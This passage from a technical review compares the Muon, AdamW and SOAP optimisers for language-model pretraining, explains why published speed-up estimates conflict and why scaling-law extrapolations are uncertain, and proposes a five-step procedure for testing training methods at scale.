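| Mathematics | 79.65 | 82.52 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
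| Common sense | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

Muon gained almost 3 points in mathematics on one model and lost more than 3 on the other. With so few runs, these differences could easily be noise.

Khona and colleagues rescaled Muon's updates to the same average size as AdamW's and then used AdamW's learning rate, rather than tuning the rate separately for each optimiser. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for scaling across widths. If they are right, it may have held Muon back. The comparison shows that Muon can work very well at this scale, but it doesn't give a token ratio between two tuned optimisers.

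Training can also fail at large scale in ways that a curve fitted to the final losses of small models would not predict. The standard version of SOAP updates its axes only every few steps, without using the newest gradient. With large batches, this caused the loss to oscillate. The oscillations died down on a model with 621 million parameters, but training diverged on one with 8 billion. Updating the axes at every step with the newest gradient removed the problem.

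### Which results conflict

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Batch size (million tokens) | How the largest model got its settings | Result for Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 0.4 or more | Formula fitted to smaller models | 1.1 times as fast as AdamW |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 1 | Carried over from smaller models, partly re-tuned | Behind AdEMAMix and MARS |
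| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.12 | Scaling rules, checked at larger sizes | 1.4 times as fast |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 4 billion | 0.13 to 16 | Tuning on models of up to 1 billion | 1.11 to 1.18 times as fast |
| Khona and colleagues | 72 billion (8 billion active) | 50 | AdamW's learning rate, with update sizes matched | Lower loss, mixed benchmarks |

Some of these studies answer different questions. NVIDIA's developers wanted to know which optimiser tolerates very large batches, because such batches let them spread training over more chips, while Semenov and colleagues mostly tested what works with small batches. The results of Wen and colleagues do conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues, because both groups estimated Muon's speed-up over tuned AdamW on Llama-style models of the same widths and depths.

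Muon's weight decay is the most likely reason. Wen and colleagues didn't adjust it for their largest models because they had classed it as a hyper-parameter that doesn't need to change with size. Their test was whether one value stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six small settings. That tolerance is too coarse for the effect they were measuring. According to the curve they fitted for AdamW, a speed-up of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the usual data corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.005.

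*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, supports this explanation. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster. Part of that gain may come from Hyperball itself, which also improved AdamW, so the fair baseline for Muon with Hyperball is AdamW with Hyperball.

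The evidence favours a real speed-up of 1.1 to 1.4 times at around 1 billion parameters, and it favours poor scaling of the settings as the cause of at least part of the reported decline. It doesn't support a general twofold speed-up over tuned AdamW. All of these ratios are based on tokens, not time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison at equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models at equal training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time.

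### How far a fitted trend can reach

Wen and colleagues also used their results to forecast what would happen at 7 billion parameters. They fitted a curve for each optimiser, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

L(N, D) = αN^(−A) + βD^(−B) + γ

At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted values give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon, so they concluded that Muon would do slightly worse. But the typical errors of the two fits were 0.003 and 0.005, both larger than the predicted gap of 0.002, so the fits aren't precise enough to show which optimiser would do better.

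Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, found that fitting a separate curve to each optimiser can give unstable coefficients. When they left out one training run at a time, the coefficient corresponding to α for AdamW averaged 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different values fitted the data about equally well within the tested range, because a larger coefficient could offset a steeper exponent. This makes the coefficients a poor basis for comparing optimisers.

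They propose estimating the exponents from AdamW alone and giving every other optimiser just two numbers, one that multiplies N and one that multiplies D. This made the estimates more stable and the extrapolations more accurate. But if an optimiser changes only how efficiently the model uses data, the formula assumes the same speed-up at every size, so it can't be used to test whether the speed-up shrinks as size increases.

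A simpler calculation shows how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose researchers measure speed-ups of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 at 0.12, 0.38 and 1.2 billion parameters, each with a standard error of 0.05. Each size is about 3.2 times the last, and a straight line through the results falls by 0.1 per step. At 12 billion parameters, two steps beyond the largest model, it predicts a speed-up of 1.0. The standard error of that prediction is

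0.05 × √(1/3 + 3²/2) ≈ 0.11

The 1/3 reflects the three measurements, the 3 is the distance in steps from the middle size, and the 2 is the sum of the tested sizes' squared distances from it. A 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the new optimiser could be clearly slower than AdamW or still 20% faster. Even this interval assumes that the trend stays straight.

### A procedure for testing at scale

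These studies suggest five steps for any training method whose developers claim that it will help larger models:

1. **Test at least three sizes.** Two sizes can show a change but not whether it follows a straight line. Where the amount of data could matter, vary it separately from model size.
2. **Re-tune both methods at each size, or scale their settings by a tested rule.** At the largest affordable size, check the rule by doubling and halving each important setting for the baseline as well as for the new method.
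3. **Compare complete runs.** Each run should finish its own learning-rate schedule.
4. **Fit a trend and report its uncertainty.** Include the variation between training seeds and the error from imperfect tuning, and try more than one formula.
5. **Check the forecast at a size not used in the fit.** Write down the prediction and its interval before training the model.

In the example above, the line predicts a speed-up of 1.1 at 3.8 billion parameters, with a standard error of 0.08. If a run at that size gave 1.3 with a standard error of 0.05, the result would be about two standard errors above the forecast. The researchers should then doubt both the straight line and its forecast that the advantage disappears at 12 billion.

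With data in proportion to parameters, a model 3.2 times as large takes about ten times the compute, so single runs at the two smaller sizes add only 11% to the compute of a run at the largest. Tuning takes more compute, which *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* limits by testing fewer settings as models grow. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute per run, so researchers test about a quarter as many combinations, centred on the best one from the previous size. A search of 64 settings then shrinks to 16, 4 and 1, and every stage takes about the same compute. The study used this method to choose Muon's settings for a model with 3.7 billion parameters.

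Researchers need to retest a scaling rule that works for one method before they apply it to another. In the DPO experiments described earlier, the best learning rate first rose with model size and then fell, so a rule fitted to the two smallest models would have wrongly predicted that it would keep rising. Settings inside an algorithm can also need to change with model size. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) found that the weaker directions in Muon's averaged gradients become even weaker as models grow, so the approximation that evens them out may need more precision in some layers.

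Researchers who can't afford to train a larger model can still report the speed-up at each size they tested and state the largest size in their claim. For example, "Muon was 1.3 times as fast as tuned AdamW at 520 million parameters" remains true even if the speed-up disappears at 70 billion.
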